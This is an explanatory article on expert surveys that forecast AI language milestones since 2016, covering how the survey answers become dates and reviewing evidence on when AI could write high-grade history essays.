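# Expert forecasts of language milestones in AI: what surveys since 2016 predicted and when machines got there

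## What the surveys asked, and why the answers bear on takeoff

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a questionnaire about the future of AI. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has sent it to machine-learning researchers four times since 2016, and a partly different team ran a similar survey in 2019. Respondents estimate when AI will manage each of a few dozen specific tasks (the "milestones"), when it will outdo human workers at everything, and what is likely to happen after that. Excluding speech transcription and reading aloud, nine of the original milestones are language tasks: three kinds of translation, three kinds of question answering, a high-school history essay, a bestselling piece of fiction and a bank's telephone service. The first respondents answered in May and June 2016, and many of them were asked about the next ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

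### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the 2016 survey, which was sent to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences. AI Impacts reran its 2016 questionnaire in 2022 and again in 2023, when it added authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers both rounds.

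| Survey | Answers collected | Authors invited | Replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) |
| 2019 | September–October 2019, some in March 2020 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 524 of 2,652 (20%) |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 738 (17%) |
| 2023 | October 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) |
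| 2024 | December 2024 | Top AI venues | 1,580 |

The 2024 survey is the most recent. In October 2025, Grace was still promising its results in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. They were out by October 2026, when the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) cited them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents and calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right because the previous year's survey had 2,778 respondents.

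About four in five of the people invited did not reply, and the share was higher in 2023. This would bias the results if non-respondents held different views. AI Impacts tried to reduce this bias by paying respondents ($50 in 2023) and by keeping the invitation vague, so that strong opinions about AI risk would have little effect on who replied. In 2016 the team also looked up a sample of non-respondents and found that respondents were less cited and somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1. But neither seniority nor citation count predicted how soon a respondent expected human-level AI, so the excess of junior researchers probably changed the forecast dates little.

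Where researchers had studied made more difference. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI much sooner than those with degrees from North America. AI Impacts found that in 2023 the group with Asian degrees was only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, so a panel representative in this respect would have given slightly earlier dates. Demographic checks cannot detect optimism itself, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists as one weakness of expert surveys that they may over-represent researchers who are hopeful about their own field.

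The 2019 figures need more care than the others. Of the 524 people who replied, 214 skipped the forecasting questions and another 14 gave unusable answers, which left Zhang and colleagues with 296 to analyse. A technical error had also dropped questions from some copies, which is why some answers date from March 2020. The team went back to all 352 of the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier forecasts, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. But they changed the wording of many questions, so AI Impacts warns in *2022 expert survey on progress in AI* that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the rounds before and after it. This matters because small changes of wording have moved these forecasts by decades.

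### Four milestones each

Between 24 and 52 people judged each milestone in the 2016 survey, so a headline such as "352 researchers predict" is misleading about any one date. The questionnaire had 32 milestones, and each person saw four, picked at random. The fewest people judged beating the best players at the video game StarCraft 2, and the most judged working out the physical laws of a virtual world. Among the language milestones, 42 people judged the history essay, 31 judged telephone banking, 27 judged the bestseller, and between 35 and 47 judged each of the rest.

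The organisers put every timing question in one of two forms and gave each respondent the same form throughout. In the fixed-probability form, respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, they estimated how likely the milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Only people who got the fixed-probability form named a year for the 50% level, so those forecasts come from fewer people than the numbers above, roughly 21 for the essay and 13 or 14 for the bestseller.

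The median of 21 answers can be a rough estimate of the whole field's view. If the 21 people are a random draw, the standard 95% confidence interval for the median of everyone they represent runs from the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest, and spans about half of the replies. When those two answers are years apart, a 2016 forecast that missed by a year or two may have missed because of which 21 people happened to get the question.

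The later surveys are more reliable because each milestone drew more answers. If each of the 738 respondents in 2022 again saw four milestones, a milestone got at most about 90 answers on average. In 2023 the list had grown to 39 tasks, and each drew around 250 estimates. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks on the 2023 list, whether or not they thought AI could already do them. That was sensible for tracking opinion over time, but it means that some respondents may have given future dates for tasks AI could already do, and that "zero years" was sometimes the correct answer.

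### What "feasible" means

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) counts a task as feasible once at least one of the richest labs could "implement" it in under a year if it wanted to. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would want to, so they were not forecasting when a product would go on sale or when teachers would start to worry about homework. The 2022 and 2023 rounds used the same test.

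This makes a milestone's date earlier than the date on which anyone sees it done. Suppose a lab unveils a working system in December. In January the lab was already less than a year from having it, so on a strict reading the task was feasible then. If "implement" is read more narrowly, as building the system from existing methods, the task became feasible when those methods were in place. If the building took four months, that was at least four months before the demonstration. A public demonstration therefore fixes the latest date at which the task can have become feasible. The true date is earlier by up to a year, or by more if the methods already existed and no lab had tried to build the system.

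This matters in practice for the 2022 survey, whose respondents answered between 12 June and 3 August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than six months after the survey opened. On the strict reading, anything ChatGPT could do to the required standard on its first day was therefore already feasible while the panel was answering.

The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that a milestone is unmet. A leading lab may not want to run a bank's phone lines or spend a year on a thriller, even if the task is feasible. Anyone who claims that a milestone is still unmet has to point to something the best systems get wrong. A high cost doesn't show that a milestone is unmet either, since the test only requires that a very rich lab could do the task.

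The wording of each milestone determines how good the result has to be, and the standards vary. The essay must earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. In the main translation milestone, the machine only has to match an amateur who is fluent in both languages but has no skill at translating, though it must do so for most types of text and most popular languages. Two of the question-answering milestones set a much higher standard, because the machine has to beat an expert on the topic who has internet access.

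### The models that arrived in between

Most of the later argument about these milestones concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Given an instruction as its opening text, such a model can continue with an essay, a translation or an answer, even though nobody built it specifically for that task. OpenAI published GPT-3, the first such model to do many of these tasks passably, in May 2020, and let outside developers use it from June. It released ChatGPT, a free chat service running on a successor to GPT-3, on 30 November 2022, and the considerably stronger GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

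The panels knew very different things when they answered. The 2016 respondents answered a year before researchers at Google described the transformer, the network design behind all of these models. The last of the 2019 answers came in two months before GPT-3. By the summer of 2022, GPT-3 had been available to outside developers for two years, and a machine-learning researcher could have tested whether it could write a history essay. The 2023 panel had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4. An error in 2022 therefore means something different from an error of the same size in 2016, because only the 2022 respondents could have checked what GPT-3 could do.

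### From milestones to takeoff

The surveys' best-known questions are about when machines will reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor. HLMI is the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to set aside tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. In 2019, the definition given to newly invited respondents only required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Full automation of labor is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

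Respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 put full automation of labor more than sixty years after HLMI, although one would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher, which may have made full automation seem harder.

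Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people doubt that AI will ever get that far. Those who think it could disagree about whether the change would take decades, years or much less. An intelligence explosion would be a fast takeoff in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, and each improved generation does that work faster than the last. The 2018 paper cites I. J. Good's work from the 1960s and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for this idea.

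AI Impacts asked three questions about an intelligence explosion. One asked how likely the feedback argument was to be broadly correct, in a version where technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Another asked for the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years. The third asked for the chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within the same two intervals. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, the typical respondent did not expect an explosion, though most gave it a real chance.

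People who argue about takeoff cite these answers because the respondents work in the field that would bring it about. But nobody can yet tell how good the answers are. Two of the questions cover periods of up to thirty years after HLMI, which has not arrived, and the argument question is about a scenario in which AI systems do nearly all research and development. The language milestones are among the few forecasts from the same panels that have come due, or nearly so. If the researchers were wrong about essays and translation, the size, direction and cause of their errors matter, because some causes would also affect their answers about takeoff and others would not.

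Grace and colleagues intended this use from the start. The panel forecast that many of the 2016 milestones would be reached within a decade, and Grace and colleagues wrote that these would provide "ground-truth evidence" about how reliable individual experts are. That was probably too hopeful, because a person who gave dates for four random milestones, of which one or two may have been about language, leaves almost nothing to score. The panel as a whole can be scored, though the test is somewhat indirect. The organisers also assigned the takeoff questions at random, so the 42 people who judged the history essay are not the same group as those who judged the intelligence explosion. Both groups were drawn at random from one pool of respondents, and the milestones test that pool's judgment.

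## Finding the experts' prediction in the survey data

The 2016 survey supports 2023, 2026 and 2036 as the panel's prediction for the history essay, so whether the panel was early or late depends on which year is used. All three years are correctly calculated from the same 42 people's replies. They differ because the organisers asked about half of those people one form of the question and the rest another, and because there is more than one way to summarise the replies as a single year.

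### Two forms of one question

A rising curve can represent a person's belief about a milestone, with years on the horizontal axis and the probability that the task will be feasible by then on the vertical axis. Both forms of the question ask for three points on that curve. Respondents supply the years in the fixed-probability form and the probabilities in the fixed-years form. A perfectly consistent person would give points on the same curve in either form, so Grace and colleagues call the two forms "logically equivalent" in their paper on the 2016 survey, but they found that respondents did not treat them as equivalent.

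The two groups' forecasts for the essay were far apart. According to AI Impacts, the median answers on the fixed-probability form were 2 years for a 10% chance, 7 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%. On the fixed-years form, the medians were a 25% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Counting from mid-2016, the chance reaches 50% in 2023 on the first form and in 2036 on the second. For mid-2026, the medians from people who named years imply a chance between 50% and 90%, while the median from people who named chances was 25%.

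In the two published accounts of the 2016 survey, the horizons for the fixed-years form differ: the paper gives 10, 25 and 50 years, and AI Impacts gives 10, 20 and 50. If the paper were right, the 2036 above would become 2041. AI Impacts is more likely to be right, because its page reproduces the wording of the question, and the later rounds, which copied the 2016 questionnaire, also used 20 years. The HLMI question is an exception, because a typo in 2016 made its last horizon 40 years instead of 50, and the organisers kept the 40 in later rounds so that the answers would stay comparable.

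### A curve for each person

To combine people who supplied years with people who supplied probabilities, the organisers needed a whole curve for everyone. They used the gamma distribution, a standard description of waiting times. Two numbers determine it, the shape *k* and the scale *θ*. When *k* is a whole number there is a simple way to picture it: the wait consists of *k* steps, one after another, each lasting *θ* years on average, and a step is no closer to finishing for having already gone on a long time. With two steps, the chance that the wait is over by year *t* is

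F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

Suppose one person had given the essay's three median answers of 2, 7 and 15 years. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 4 years fits them well, reaching 10% after 2.1 years, 50% after 6.7 and 90% after 15.6. It cannot pass exactly through all three points because only its shape and scale can be adjusted. Grace and colleagues therefore used least squares, choosing the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers.

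This curve is only an illustration. The medians of 2, 7 and 15 each come from a separate set of answers, so it's possible that no respondent gave all three. The organisers fitted curves to individual respondents' answers, so nobody can recover their final figure from the published medians alone.

Grace and colleagues also cleaned up the answers before fitting, as they describe in their preprint on the 2023 round. They discarded any set of answers in which the chance of a task being feasible went down over time; 196 participants gave at least one such set. Some people typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, and the team converted it. The team entered "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years, and they report that the results did not depend on how large that number was.

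A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, so it can't properly represent the view that a task is already feasible. This hardly mattered in 2016, but by 2023 that view was reasonable for several language tasks, and the method could only treat it as "very soon".

The fixed-years form has a related weakness with near-term tasks, because its earliest horizon is ten years. Suppose a respondent gives a task a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years. A gamma curve with shape 1 that fits this answer reaches 50% after 3.0 years and 99% after twenty, while one with shape 2 reaches 50% after 4.3 years and 99.6% after twenty. Rounding the twenty-year answer to 99 or 100 could therefore move the implied date by more than a year. This is tolerable for the essay in 2016. But in 2022 and 2023, half of the panel could not say "next year", so any date within the first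 decade that the analysis gives them depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on their answers.

### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines the aggregate forecast as the average of all the individual curves from both forms of the question, which gives the mean probability across respondents for each future year. The aggregate date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. For the essay milestone in the 2016 survey, the average reached 50% at 9.6 years, so Grace and colleagues wrote "by 2026" in their abstract.

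Including the fixed-years respondents accounts for most of the difference between 7 and 9.6 years, as a rough calculation shows. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 17 years fits their median answers about as well as the earlier curve fits the others, giving probabilities of 24%, 50% and 88% at 10, 20 and 50 years. At 10.6 years, the fixed-probability curve gives 74% and the fixed-years curve gives 26%, for an average of 50%. This estimate of 10.6 years is within a year or so of the published figure, even though it uses two invented respondents in place of 42 real ones. It is well below 13.5 years, the midpoint between 7 and 20, because the method averages probabilities rather than dates.

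Averaging dates would have been a poor idea anyway, because a single "never" would have made the average infinite. In an average of curves, a person who says "never" contributes roughly zero probability at every date, which makes the predicted date later but not infinite.

The averaging can also produce a date that neither group gave. For translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document, the fixed-probability respondents' median was 20 years for even odds, and the fixed-years respondents' median was a 50% chance within 20 years. The two forms agreed for once, yet the aggregate was 16.6 years. This can happen when, for example, three people's curves all have shape 2 and reach 50% after 8, 20 and 50 years. By year 20 the curves are at 92%, 50% and 15%, which average 52%, so the average curve reaches 50% earlier, after 18.7 years. The average is above 50% at year 20 because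 the late person's curve has already reached 15%, while the early person's is only 8 points short of 100%. With a different mix of people, the shift could go the other way.

The published charts also show a bar around each aggregate date, running from the year the average curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. Grace and colleagues warn that these bars show how unsure the respondents were, not the survey's margin of error. Surveying many more people would not necessarily shorten them.

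### Two meanings of "median"

Much of the confusion in later accounts comes from the word "median". In the 2016 paper's table of milestones, the essay's 9.6 appears under "median (years)" and is the point where the averaged probability curve crosses 50%. In AI Impacts' table for the same survey, the essay's 7 is the median of individual replies. "The median forecast for the essay" can therefore correctly refer to either number, and AI Impacts' page has a note on the ambiguity.

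People who have graded the panel's forecasts have had to choose between the aggregate and the answers to the fixed-probability question. Levermore (2023) used the fixed-probability question to grade the 32 milestones, which puts the essay milestone in 2023, while the abstract gives 2026. The 2016 paper itself uses both kinds of figure for HLMI. Its headline figure is the aggregate, 45 years away, or 2061. But when Grace and colleagues compare their panel with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, they give their experts' prediction as 2057, the median answer to the fixed-probability question. That is fair for the comparison, but a reader could easily mistake 2057 for the same statistic as the headline figure.

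The choice of measure affects how many milestones the 2016 panel seems to have expected within ten years, as well as the date for each one. Grace and colleagues say that the panel expected 20 of the 32 milestones in that time, based on the aggregate forecast. The count is 28 based on the median answers on the fixed-probability form, and 16 based on the fixed-years form, counting milestones with a median chance of at least 50% within ten years. People arguing over whether the panel was too optimistic about 2026 can therefore each cite a count that favors their side.

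### How much the form of the question moves the answer

Every round of the AI Impacts survey has shown a framing effect, in which two ways of asking the same question draw different answers. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the averaged curve for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among people given the fixed-probability form and after 34 years among those given the fixed-years form. Combining them gave 24 years, or 2047. The gap between the forms was larger than the 13-year fall in the combined forecast since 2022, the result that most coverage of the survey highlighted. The fall was still real, since even the fixed-years group's 34 years was less than the 37 years of the combined forecast in 2022.

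The effect was smaller in 2016, or at least harder to detect with fewer respondents. Grace and colleagues' regression, which controlled for region, seniority, citations and gender, implies that fixed-probability respondents expected HLMI about 29% sooner than fixed-years respondents, with a p-value of 0.044, just under the usual threshold. The difference was much larger for some individual occupations. The median fixed-probability respondent gave the job of AI researcher a 50% chance of being automatable within 50 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave it 10%.

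Among the language milestones, the effect is largest for the telephone banker. Fixed-probability respondents thought it 90% likely that machines could do the job within ten years, while fixed-years respondents thought it 40% likely. The two figures were 90% and 50% for factoid questions, and 90% and 62.5% for a bestseller within fifty years. But the fixed-years group was more optimistic about transcribing speech, with a 65% chance within ten years against 50%, and about the newly discovered language, with 20% against 10%. Across all eleven language and speech milestones at the ten-year mark, the fixed-years group gave lower chances on seven, the same on two and higher on two. Around twenty people answered each form of each question, so the two reversals could easily be chance.

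Nobody has established why the forms get different answers. One guess is that respondents treat the numbers in the question as hints. Seeing fifty years mentioned may make them think the task could take that long, while being asked for a 90% date may lead them to imagine the task being nearly certain. The respondents' training doesn't seem to be the cause, because AI Impacts had already seen the same tendency when it tried the questions on paid online workers.

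It is also unclear which form gives more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues looked for guidance in the research on forecasting, found none that settled the question, and averaged the two. Equal weighting was reasonable without better evidence, but the aggregate dates partly depend on it. A 60–40 split would have moved every date on the list where the two forms disagreed.

### The forecasts for each milestone

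The figures below cover the nine language milestones and also speech transcription and reading aloud. Years in brackets count from 2016. The "chance by 2026" column gives the median ten-year answer on the fixed-years form. The last two columns come from the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

| Milestone | Median answer, 2016 | Aggregate date, 2016 | Chance by 2026, 2016 | Fall in years to wait, 2022 to 2023 | Place among 39 tasks, 2023 |
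| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 7 years (2023) | 8.0 years (2024) | 50% | 2.7 | 9th |
| Translate speech, learning from subtitled films | 10 years (2026) | 10.0 years (2026) | 30% | 2.7 | 16th |
| Translate a new language from one bilingual document | 20 years (2036) | 16.6 years (2033) | 20% | 2.5 | 27th |
| Telephone banking | 6 years (2022) | 8.2 years (2024) | 40% | 1.2 | 15th |
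| Factoid questions | 5 years (2021) | 7.2 years (2023) | 50% | 1.6 | 4th |
| Open-ended factual questions | 10 years (2026) | 9.8 years (2026) | 50% | 2.3 | 8th |
| Questions with no definite answer | 10 years (2026) | 10.0 years (2026) | 40% | 5.0 | 12th |
| High-school history essay | 7 years (2023) | 9.6 years (2026) | 25% | 1.2 | 2nd |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 30 years (2046) | 33.0 years (2049) | 1% | 6.1 | 26th |
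| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 years (2026) | 7.8 years (2024) | 65% | 2.7 | 7th |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 years (2026) | 9.0 years (2025) | 50% | 1.9 | 6th |

For 2016, choosing the median answer over the aggregate date moves each milestone by at most 3.4 years, and five of the eleven by a year or less. The choice matters most where the forecast period is short and the difference is a large part of it, as with the milestones for essays, phone banking and factoid questions. The median answers also cluster on round numbers. Five of the eleven are exactly ten years, which suggests that many respondents meant "about a decade" and were not finely distinguishing between, say, reading aloud and answering open-ended questions. The aggregate dates for those five range from 7.8 to 10.0 years, and their decimals make them look more precise than the answers they are based on.

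A column for 2019 would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues asked their panel about near-term milestones, including the bestselling novel, but they changed the wording. Readers would see a 2019 date between 2016 and 2022 as part of a trend, when some of the movement might come from those changes.

For 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues published the aggregate dates of most milestones only as dots on charts. Reading a dot by eye could easily be off by a year, which is as large as the errors in dispute for these tasks. But all except six of the 39 tasks in 2023 had at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, and none of those six is a language task, so every milestone in the table had a 2023 aggregate date of 2033 or earlier. The 2016 survey had put the bestseller at 2049, so its date moved at least sixteen years earlier. That was unusual, because 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and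 colleagues compared with their 2016 dates had moved later. The chart of 2023 forecasts appears to run from soonest to latest, judging by the tasks whose dates the preprint does state, and the essay is second, after writing simple Python code.

The column on the fall between 2022 and 2023 uses only fixed-probability answers, and compares the average number of years to a 50% chance after leaving out the most extreme replies. These waiting times should shrink a little even if nobody changes their mind. The surveys were about fourteen months apart, so someone who held to the same calendar date would have given an answer about 1.2 years shorter in 2023. The waits for the essay and for phone banking fell by almost exactly that much. On this measure, the panel's calendar date for the essay barely changed in the year ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 95% interval for the essay's fall runs from −0.2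 to 2.7 years, however, so the data can't rule out a shift of a year or so in either direction. Only the wait for the bestseller, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.7 years, clearly fell by more than the time between surveys would explain.

The aggregates also depend slightly on how the answers are processed, which is another reason not to rely on small differences. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, but the same answers gave 2060 after the team changed some code and improved the data cleaning.

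### Which figure to use

The aggregate date is the better default for reporting when the panel expected a milestone. It uses everyone who answered, and Grace and colleagues calculated it in the same way in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so differences between those rounds reflect changes in the answers more than in the calculation. The median answer is the right figure for comparisons with older surveys of experts, which mostly used the fixed-probability form. It also describes what a typical respondent had in mind, but it leaves out half of the panel, usually the half that expected longer waits.

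Very near dates are an exception. When a milestone in the 2022 or 2023 survey was a year or two away, or already past, the median answer is more trustworthy than the aggregate, because it comes directly from what respondents wrote. The aggregate at that range depends on curves drawn through points at ten, twenty and fifty years.

A milestone should be called early or late only if that holds for both figures. The essay was early by both if a lab could have produced it before mid-2023, and late by both if no lab could until after the start of 2026. If it became possible between those dates, it was late by the median answer but early by the aggregate, and the panel should be described as about right.

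Scoring the panel's probabilities rather than its dates requires a probability for a specific time. The fixed-years answers provide one for mid-2026 without curve-fitting. The result again depends on whose answers are scored, since a 25% chance for the essay and a chance of more than 50% will get quite different scores from the same outcome.

Comparing the milestone forecasts with the longer forecasts requires using the same statistic for both. The 2016 median answers give an HLMI date of 2057, and the aggregate gives 2061, so an error measured from either statistic bears on that statistic's HLMI date. Taking the earlier date for the essay milestone and the later one for HLMI would make the panel seem to expect language milestones too soon and everything else too late, when part of the contrast came from switching statistics.

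## Judging the writing milestones: school essays and bestselling fiction

On the most natural reading of the essay milestone, a leading lab's AI could write a high-grade history essay by November 2022 at the latest. The bestseller milestone has no such date. AI may have written part or most of several novels that sold well or attracted large advances in 2025 and 2026, but nobody has established this for any of them.

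### What the essay has to do

Grace and colleagues give the full wording of each milestone in an appendix to their paper on the 2016 survey. The essay milestone requires an essay for a high-school history class that "would receive high grades and ...", and the sample question is how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. A good answer needs accurate facts and a causal argument, so a merely fluent essay shouldn't count.

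The wording doesn't specify a length, a country, a grade or whether the teacher knows who wrote the essay. But "would receive" only makes sense if the teacher marks it as a student's work, since many teachers would give zero to anything they knew a machine had written. The most useful evidence therefore comes from markers who didn't know which essays AI had written. None of the large tests matches the milestone exactly. Several used university assignments, which should be harder than high-school ones, and few were about history.

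### Marks for AI essays, 2021 to 2023

GPT-3 could write a passable history essay with some help. TNW's *Who writes better essays* (2021) describes a test by the education website EduRef, in which professors set assignments in four subjects and marked anonymous papers by GPT-3, undergraduates and recent graduates. GPT-3 got a B-minus for an essay on American exceptionalism, while the human writers got a B and a C+. But the project manager had generated two drafts and chosen the one that looked more like an essay, because the other usually just restated the prompt. EduRef also edited the papers lightly for length and repetition. A college B-minus might earn an A in some high schools, but a system that often fails to produce an essay hasn't really met the milestone.

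The results were much better by the end of 2022. OpenAI released davinci-003, an improved model from the GPT-3 family, within days of ChatGPT, and *The death of the short-form physics essay in the coming AI revolution* (Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on an exam at Durham University. The exam is close to the milestone in subject, despite the paper's title, because the course covers the history and philosophy of physics. One question was whether seventeenth-century Europe had a scientific revolution, and another was which advance in natural philosophy between 1100 and 1400 mattered most. Five markers independently graded ten scripts by the model, each with five answers of about 300 words, and the average was 71%. That is a First, the top class of British degree, and equals the students' usual average on the course.

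The markers knew AI had written every script, though, which may have made them harsher or more generous. The team also put some historical knowledge into the prompts, for example by asking davinci-003 to argue for a particular medieval thinker. They did this because they needed ten different scripts, whereas a student would need only one. They left the text unedited and rejected an answer only if it was too similar to an earlier one.

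Levermore graded the 2016 forecasts in early 2023 and ruled that the essay milestone was unmet, partly because a high-school teacher had judged two ChatGPT history essays below average, at 9 out of 20 or lower. This test is closer to the milestone's wording than any of the larger ones, but it covered only two essays, and the quality of ChatGPT's work depended heavily on the prompt.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes scores on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. The top score is 5.

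| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP US History | 4 | 5 |
| AP World History | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Language | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4 scored in about the top 11% of candidates in US history but between the 8th and 22nd percentiles in English literature. The history scores combine multiple-choice questions with written answers, and OpenAI didn't publish separate marks for the essays. A model with an excellent memory for facts could have done well enough on the multiple-choice questions to make up for mediocre essays. The low English scores fit this explanation, since essays count for more than half of the mark in those exams and less than half in history. So does the result on the only pure writing test in the table, from an entrance exam for graduate schools, where both models scored around the 54th percentile. But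 the English exams largely test close reading of unfamiliar passages, so a score of 2 there doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote bad history essays. The AP results are consistent with the milestone being met but don't prove that it was.

Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *AI, write an essay for me*, criticised OpenAI for publishing only combined scores, and for giving the models a template and an example of a good human essay. For their own test, in March 2023, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a one-line prompt on each of 90 topics, and took one student essay on each topic from an online forum. 111 German secondary-school teachers rated the essays from 0 to 6 on seven criteria, without knowing where each had come from. The students' essays averaged 3.69, GPT-3.5's 4.36 and GPT-4's 4.68. GPT-4's lead over the students was widest for command of language (5.25 against 3.90), but it was also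 a full point ahead on logic and composition.

Length doesn't explain the ratings. The published version, *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (2023), explains that the team asked for only 200 words because ChatGPT tended to write too much, and the AI essays were on average about 90 words shorter than the students'. But the students were writing in a foreign language and had posted their work to get feedback, so beating them doesn't necessarily mean earning a high grade. The topics also needed few facts. Invented facts could be a serious problem in an essay on whaling, but Herbold and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't a problem with topics like whether schools should teach cooperation or competition.

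*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes the most realistic test. In the summer of 2023, the researchers submitted 63 scripts by GPT-4 to five real psychology exams at the University of Reading, using accounts for 33 invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the study, gave the AI scripts grades about half a degree class higher on average than those of real students. Only 16% of the students' scripts scored above the AI median. The markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI scripts and mentioned AI in two of those cases.

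Only 17 of the scripts were essays, each about 1,500 words long, and the rest were sets of short answers. The 14 second-year essays had a higher median grade than almost any random group of 14 student essays. The three final-year essays did badly, beating a random group of three only 19% of the time, but three essays are too few to establish much, and the milestone is about high school anyway. Although the subject was psychology, the essays had to discuss and cite real research. A model that can do this for a second-year university exam could probably answer the whaling question well enough for a high-school teacher.

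A smaller test included subjects closer to history. Maya Bodnick, a Harvard student, asked professors and teaching assistants to grade seven first-year essays by GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes first Harvard semester in humanities and social sciences experiment*, the topics included presidential government in Latin America, and Bodnick told the graders that each essay was written by either her or GPT-4. The grades ranged from A to B-minus, with one pass, although a correction to Bodnick's own account, Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*, removes one of these grades.

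### Copied text and machine-written text

The plagiarism detectors that schools had in 2016 compare an essay with a large collection of existing texts and report how much of it matches, so they find little in an essay that a model has newly written. When Yeadon and colleagues ran their ten scripts through two of these programs, Turnitin reported an average match of 7% and Grammarly 2%, and the only matching text was the exam questions. At Reading, the system for essay exams also checked for matching text, and the markers flagged none of the 17 AI essays.

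AI-text detectors instead estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, partly from how predictable each word is. Schools didn't have them in 2016, and the early ones were poor. OpenAI's detector rated eight of the ten Durham scripts as very unlikely to be AI-written. GPTZero, another detector, flagged possible AI writing in all ten but rated only one as likely to be entirely AI-written. Scarfe and colleagues report that OpenAI's detector identified only 26% of AI text and that the company quietly withdrew it.

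Detectors have since become much better at recognising unedited AI text. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (2026) describes a trial in which GPTZero gave essays known to be human a median probability of 0.93 of being human, and gave unedited AI essays 0.01. However, it wrongly gave 2.7% of the application essays from 2021–22, before ChatGPT, a probability below 0.5. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide for teachers, also describes detectors as quite effective on raw ChatGPT output.

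If "plagiarism detectors" includes AI-text detectors, an essay pasted straight from ChatGPT would probably fail today. It would have passed in November 2022, when schools had no way to detect it. The milestone would therefore have been met and later unmet, even though AI got no worse at writing essays. This is a good reason to judge the milestone by what the words meant in 2016, when plagiarism meant copying. The argument for counting AI-text detectors is that a school's "plagiarism check" may now look for both copying and AI text, because Turnitin sells both kinds of detection.

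Even on that reading, the milestone depends on whether a lab could produce an essay that passes, and a lab isn't limited to ChatGPT's usual style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested passages of fiction in the styles of well-known authors. Detectors caught 97% of the passages that chatbots wrote from ordinary prompts, but only 3% of those written by models trained further on the complete works of the author they were imitating. A lab could presumably do the same with good student essays.

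The date for the essay milestone therefore depends on how strictly one reads the wording:

| Reading of the milestone | Main evidence | Feasible no later than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A college B-minus counts as a high grade | EduRef's test, in TNW | May 2020 (GPT-3) |
| High marks for short essays, with checks for copying | Yeadon and colleagues | November 2022 (davinci-003) |
| High marks from unsuspecting markers for long essays, with checks for copying | Scarfe and colleagues | March 2023 (GPT-4) |
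| High marks, with checks for AI text as well | Chakrabarty and colleagues, on fiction | 2025 |

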